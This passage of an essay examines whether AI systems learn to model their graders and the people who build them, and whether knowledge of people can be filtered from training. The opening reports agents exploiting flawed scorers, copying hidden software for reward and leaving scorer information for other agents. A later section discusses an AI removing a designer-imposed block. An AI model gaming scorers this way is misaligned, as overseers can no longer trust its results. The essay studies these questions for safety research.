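The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste in programming style over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so training had made them more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

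Both versions had learned from the same text, so the change must have come from training on scores. But even the early version could adjust its behaviour after reading about a grader, which required it to already have the concept. The results are consistent with text supplying the concept of a grader and scored training making the model more likely to use it. They don't show whether scored training could have produced the concept by itself.

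OpenAI's investigation of the July incident also supports this. Cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the models involved. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate hidden software by observing how it behaved. The agent found a way to copy the original instead, and the scorer rewarded it. Enough rewards like that give a model an incentive to check whether the next scorer has a similar gap.

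Neither explanation covers everything the agents did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scorer worked and leave the information for others. At least one agreed to end its run early, with much of its allowance unused, though METR could not determine what came of it. OpenAI shut agents down once they had submitted their work, so these agents could not use what they learned to improve their own scores. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this behavior.

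### Modelling the program or its authors

An agent can model its scorer without modeling people. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark's team, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. To choose that answer, it needed to know one rule of the grading program, but not why anyone would write that rule.

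In other cases the model has to consider the test's designers. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models suspected a trap and did what the user wanted instead. A model that suspects a trap is reasoning about what the person who set it is trying to find out. The researchers taught models about the grader through documents partly to avoid this suspicion.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more elaborate case, in which a model that had not yet received its alignment training reasoned about what its designers would want it to think they wanted it to think. This recursive reasoning about minds wasn't obviously useful, since it could justify almost any reading of the situation.

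An agent can also exploit a scorer without modelling it. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing program that drove in circles hitting the same targets, because the game awarded points for hitting targets and not for finishing. In both cases, trial and error strengthened behaviour that happened to score well. Neither program had learned from human text or needed any information about a scorer or the people who wrote it.

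### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have tested whether agents not trained on human text will learn to investigate a flawed scorer. An experiment could use simple simulated worlds where the written task is to collect all the red and blue blocks. An accurate scorer counts both colours, while a flawed one counts only red or only blue. A panel in each world shows which colours count, but visiting it takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the scorer is flawed. The experiment would compare four groups of agents, which differ in whether they start from a language model and whether they are trained with an accurate or a flawed scorer.

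| Group | Expected if pressure from the task is enough | Expected if knowledge from text is needed |
|---|---|---|
| No human text, accurate scorer | Ignores the panel | Ignores the panel |
| No human text, flawed scorer | Seeks out the panel | Ignores the panel |
| Human text, accurate scorer | Learns to ignore the panel | May keep checking the panel |
| Human text, flawed scorer | Seeks out the panel | Seeks out the panel |

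The group with no text and a flawed scorer matters most. In a world this small, its agents would almost certainly learn by trial and error to visit the panel, because doing so raises their score. That might be just a habit, like running right. To find out, researchers would have to move the agents to new worlds where information about the scorer is in a different place and form. Agents that had learned that something determines their score would search for it, while agents with only a habit would go to the panel's old location.

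A further experiment would be needed to test whether agents model the people who write the scorers. The researchers could remove the panel and have several people write scorers, each with their own way of laying out a world and things they tend to forget. A comparison group would train on scorers with flaws chosen at random. If agents could use an author's style to predict the flaws in that author's new worlds, they would have learned a behavioural model of the author without reading anything.

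When the authors first revise their scorers after learning how agents have exploited them, an agent's expectations would show whether it has a psychological model of the authors. An agent that has only counted past flaws will expect the same flaws again, while one that represents what the authors were trying to measure will expect them to have fixed the flaws that agents exploited most.

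## Attempts to keep people out of a system's model

If capable systems are driven to model people, keeping people out of their models should be difficult, and the difficulty is a rough measure of the drive's strength. AI safety researchers have proposed at least three ways to keep people out, mostly without experimental evidence. Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models have since run experiments that are relevant to the same problem.

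### Approved models of minds

Yudkowsky uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out orders. His behaviorist genie would model minds only in ways its designers have approved. It could learn anything about metals, cells and machines, but it would have only coarse models of people, perhaps only behavioural ones. Yudkowsky hoped it could still achieve something important with technology while understanding too little about its programmers to manipulate them.

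The restriction could work in two ways. The AI could recognise when a question involves a mind and use an approved model to answer it. This assumes that software can tell which questions involve minds, which is hard when people affect so much else. Alternatively, the designers could build an AI that cannot rewrite itself and uses only algorithms they know, and then approve each new subject before the AI studies it. This assumes that they can keep up with the AI, which Yudkowsky pointed out might try to start a new model of humans every second, and someone would have to check every attempt.

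He also worried that most of the work of making an AI safe would remain, and that an AI ignorant of minds could not help with some of it, such as working out what people value. He still thought that keeping an AI ignorant of minds was one of the few restrictions that might make it safer without making it useless.

### The basement and the number 333

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers the more general problem of stopping an AI from modelling a chosen part of reality. An AI that can change itself might remove such a restriction, so a lasting exclusion would also have to leave it with no incentive to model the excluded part. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this.

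One of his examples is an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. But the basement affects things outside it. A freezer adds to the electricity bill, and a workshop makes noise. An AI that predicts the bill and the noise as accurately as possible will probably build something that functions as a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one.

His other example is a good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. Hiding this one fact would mean interfering with ordinary arithmetic. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore this rule whenever 333 came up. Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 would also show that 333 is not prime.

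In mathematics, the remaining facts settle the missing one exactly. In the world they usually leave some error, but it can be small. Suppose a program controls the ventilation in an office, and its designers don't want it to know how many people are inside. The number averages 100, with a standard deviation of 30. They delete the headcount from the program's data but keep two readings that it needs for its job, carbon dioxide and humidity. By itself, the carbon dioxide reading suggests a headcount with a typical error of 15 people, and the humidity reading suggests one with a typical error of 20. If the errors are independent and everything follows a normal distribution, the best estimate from both has a typical error $\sigma$ given by

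$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{30^2} + \frac{1}{15^2} + \frac{1}{20^2}$$

which comes to about 11 people. The estimate itself is

$$14 + 0.55\,c + 0.31\,h$$

where $c$ and $h$ are the headcounts that the two readings suggest. This recovers 86% of the variation in a number that the designers deleted. If the right amount of fresh air depends on how many people are breathing, training will push the program towards weights like these. Nothing in its data has the label "people", but the weighted sum serves as a headcount.

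If the designers deleted the humidity reading as well, the program could still recover 80% of the variation. Deleting both readings would prevent this, but the program could then hardly control the ventilation. Many weak proxies are even harder to remove. With ten independent readings, each with a typical error of 30 people, the program could recover 91% of the variation, and the designers would have to delete nine of them to reduce this to 50%. Real data can be just as redundant. In one case, networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of a medical scan as from the whole scan.

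Yudkowsky also gave the best reply to this objection. Designers want an exclusion for some practical reason, and it only has to work well enough for that purpose. They may not need an AI that predicts everything else perfectly while knowing nothing at all about the excluded part. If the designers of the ventilation program were worried that it would manipulate the staff, an estimate of the headcount does no harm, because the program can tell from the two readings how many people are breathing but not what any of them wants or fears.

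This reply works well for systems with undemanding tasks, because training rebuilds only the part of the missing information that the task uses. It works less well when success depends on what people think. A program that must persuade the staff to close the windows would benefit from the information its designers wanted to exclude.

A very capable AI might also notice the exclusion and object to it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, imagines an AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices the block, cannot rule out that a hostile intelligence posing as its makers put it there, and removes it out of loyalty to the real ones. The post acknowledges that this is a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. A more ordinary case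 seems more likely to matter for models of humans. An AI that has to check whether an order really comes from its owner has a reason to learn about people, whatever its designers have excluded.

### Training only on science

Designers could also keep information about people out of training from the start. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, which would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to make sure that it isn't modeling anything beyond those problems. As with the behaviorist genie, the hope is that a system ignorant of people would be much less able to trick them.

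The proposal assumes that such problems are enough to produce a powerful system, and that the tools can detect thoughts about the outside world. It also assumes that the problems reveal little about people. They would reveal something, as competition problems do, but far less than ordinary text does.

Hubinger doubted that training alone would make STEM AI safe. He thought the system that scored best on the problems would probably have goals that conflict with those of humans, such as acquiring resources. Safety would therefore depend on limiting its reasoning to the problems, and even that might fail, because the system could create other models that reason about the outside world. He suggested either preventing the system from containing any goal-directed process, or ensuring that any such process has goals only about its immediate output. He expected both to be easier without human models,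 because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent.

He also questioned how useful the system would be. It might cure major diseases, but it could not help make other AI systems safe, since its own safety depends on not thinking about humans. It could even make things worse by producing technology that makes other powerful AI easier to build. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah doubted whether such a system would stay ignorant of people as it became more capable.

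In 2020 Hubinger left open whether machine learning would do as well on scientific problems as on language. Narrow systems such as GraphCast and Minimo learned without human text, but the strongest theorem provers of 2026 started as language models. This suggests that leaving out human text makes strong systems harder to build, though it doesn't show that STEM AI is impossible.

### A city inferred from distances

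If Yudkowsky's objection is right, a system will work out a missing fact from the facts connected to it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models do this during training. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the coded city to another city at least 2,000 km away, with some error added to the distances. None gave the coded city's real name.

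One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves at most two points, and a third usually shows which is right. To use this, the model had to combine statements it had seen separately in training. When the researchers asked which city the code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. The model could also use the answer. When asked what people commonly eat in the city, it gave the correct food a probability of 57%, although the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

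In another experiment, each hint gave almost no information. The researchers trained models on the results of single tosses of coins, some of which landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities that the trained models then gave for each bias, for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a related finding that models can infer from examples what behaviour they are being trained to display.

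These results support the objection, but the experiments made the inference fairly easy. The training data contained thousands of statements about the same few hidden facts, whereas in ordinary text, hints are mixed with a lot of irrelevant material. The models were also unreliable on harder tasks, such as working out which two mathematical functions had produced a set of numbers. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far more capable than either.

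The models also already knew about Paris, and the experiment withheld only the connection between Paris and a code name. A model that had never read about Paris could perhaps have placed City 50337 on a map, but it could not have inferred from the distances what people eat there. Similarly, a system with no knowledge of people would have much less to build on than one missing a few facts about them.

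### Filtering a subject out of the training data

Removing a whole subject has worked better than this might suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) after removing text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, between 8% and 9% of all documents. A weaker filter used a trained classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones.

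The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo methods that try to remove knowledge after training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Anthropic ran a similar experiment and also reduced its models' harmful knowledge without otherwise making them worse.

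Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a more precise filter. To remove medical knowledge, they hid individual words and phrases, so that mostly harmless documents could stay in the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. A model trained with whole documents removed matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, but its knowledge of biology suffered only slightly.

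Filtering also had more effect on larger models. This is evidence, at least at this size, against the idea that more capable models will reconstruct whatever is missing. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. They cite the early example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They also note that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without mentioning that subject, so a filter that looks for the subject will miss it.

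In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in *DETER* that a filtered model can quickly catch up with an unfiltered one by one measure. They removed the fifth of the training data that was most medical, then measured how much medical text the filtered model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried suppressing the subject throughout training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents.

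| Method | Medical tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Medical tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is a tiny fraction of the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. But O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the wording of medical articles. A model can probably learn how such articles sound long before it learns much medicine. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, so more of it remains in documents that weren't filtered out.

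The last row of the table suggests that filtering leaves much behind, and that active suppression can reduce what remains. At the larger size, suppression increased the reading needed 20-fold with little effect on general performance, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

### Why people are harder to remove than medicine

Nobody appears to have trained a language model on text from which they had removed knowledge of people in general, possibly because filtering works poorly on a subject that appears in most documents. For example, a filter might remove 99% of the documents on a subject, and nothing else, from a training set of a billion documents. If one document in a thousand deals with the subject, the filter misses 10,000 documents, or 0.001% of what is left. If 90% of documents contain something about people, the filter misses 9 million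 of them, or 8% of what is left, and deletes 89% of the training set.

Knowledge of people is also hard to separate from other knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) faced a mild form of this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, when they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their basic filter deleted only biology articles, while their strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A filter for people would have to consider history, law, economics and fiction, as well as manuals written to anticipate readers' mistakes.

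Shilov and colleagues' own method keeps the articles but reserves part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology can change only that part, which is erased after training. In a simpler test with two languages, unlabelled text in the unwanted language still mostly changed the reserved part, so the method tolerates some labelling mistakes. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. If the unwanted subject were people, however, most of the training text would train the reserved part, and erasing it would leave very little of what the network had learned.

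O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. They point to earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Knowledge of people includes both kinds. Few documents explain hook turns in Melbourne, but a great many show that people resent being insulted.

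The closest attempts exclude subjects that are broad but still much narrower than people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, including stories about evil machines, but kept basic facts about AI. Their filter flagged about 9% of the data. They wanted to change how the model behaves when told that it is an AI. In test dilemmas, it chose the harmful option 31% of the time, down from 45%. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding invented examples of well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%. Developers who mainly want good behaviour may therefore have little reason to attempt a harder exclusion, such as removing people.

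The training data for Talkie, a language model released in April 2026, was meant to exclude everything written after 1930. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model did about as well on basic language and arithmetic as an identical model trained on modern web pages, so a model can work without a great deal of knowledge. But some later writing must have got into the data, because Talkie could state that Franklin D. Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* (2026). No text from 1930 could imply that. Checking a document's date is also much easier than checking whether it reveals anything about how people think.

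Commercial developers routinely remove information about particular people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal details from all the text used in a model's initial training. This protects individuals, but it hardly reduces what a model learns about people in general. In the experiments on Reddit comments, a model could often infer where someone lived even after software had removed the place names.

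Removing human models after training looks no easier. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified a very small set of parameters that language models depend on to reason about what others believe. Disturbing these parameters also damaged the models' ability to understand language. That fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that a model used mostly the same mechanisms for beliefs, photographs and copied lists. If a model has no separate part for reasoning about minds, removing that ability would damage other abilities too.

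Changing what a model says about minds is much easier than keeping it from modelling people. Developers train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. Kim, Street and Rocca (2026) investigated whether this also weakens chatbots' ability to reason about the minds of others, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They found that such claims can be suppressed without weakening that ability. A chatbot that denies having a mind may therefore still be good at modelling its users' minds.

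Even if information about people were successfully kept out of a system's training data, the system might still learn about them in use. O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models answered well despite having learned almost nothing about the subject in training. A developer can try to keep such passages away from a model when the subject is biological weapons, but a system that works with people receives information about them in every request, correction and complaint.
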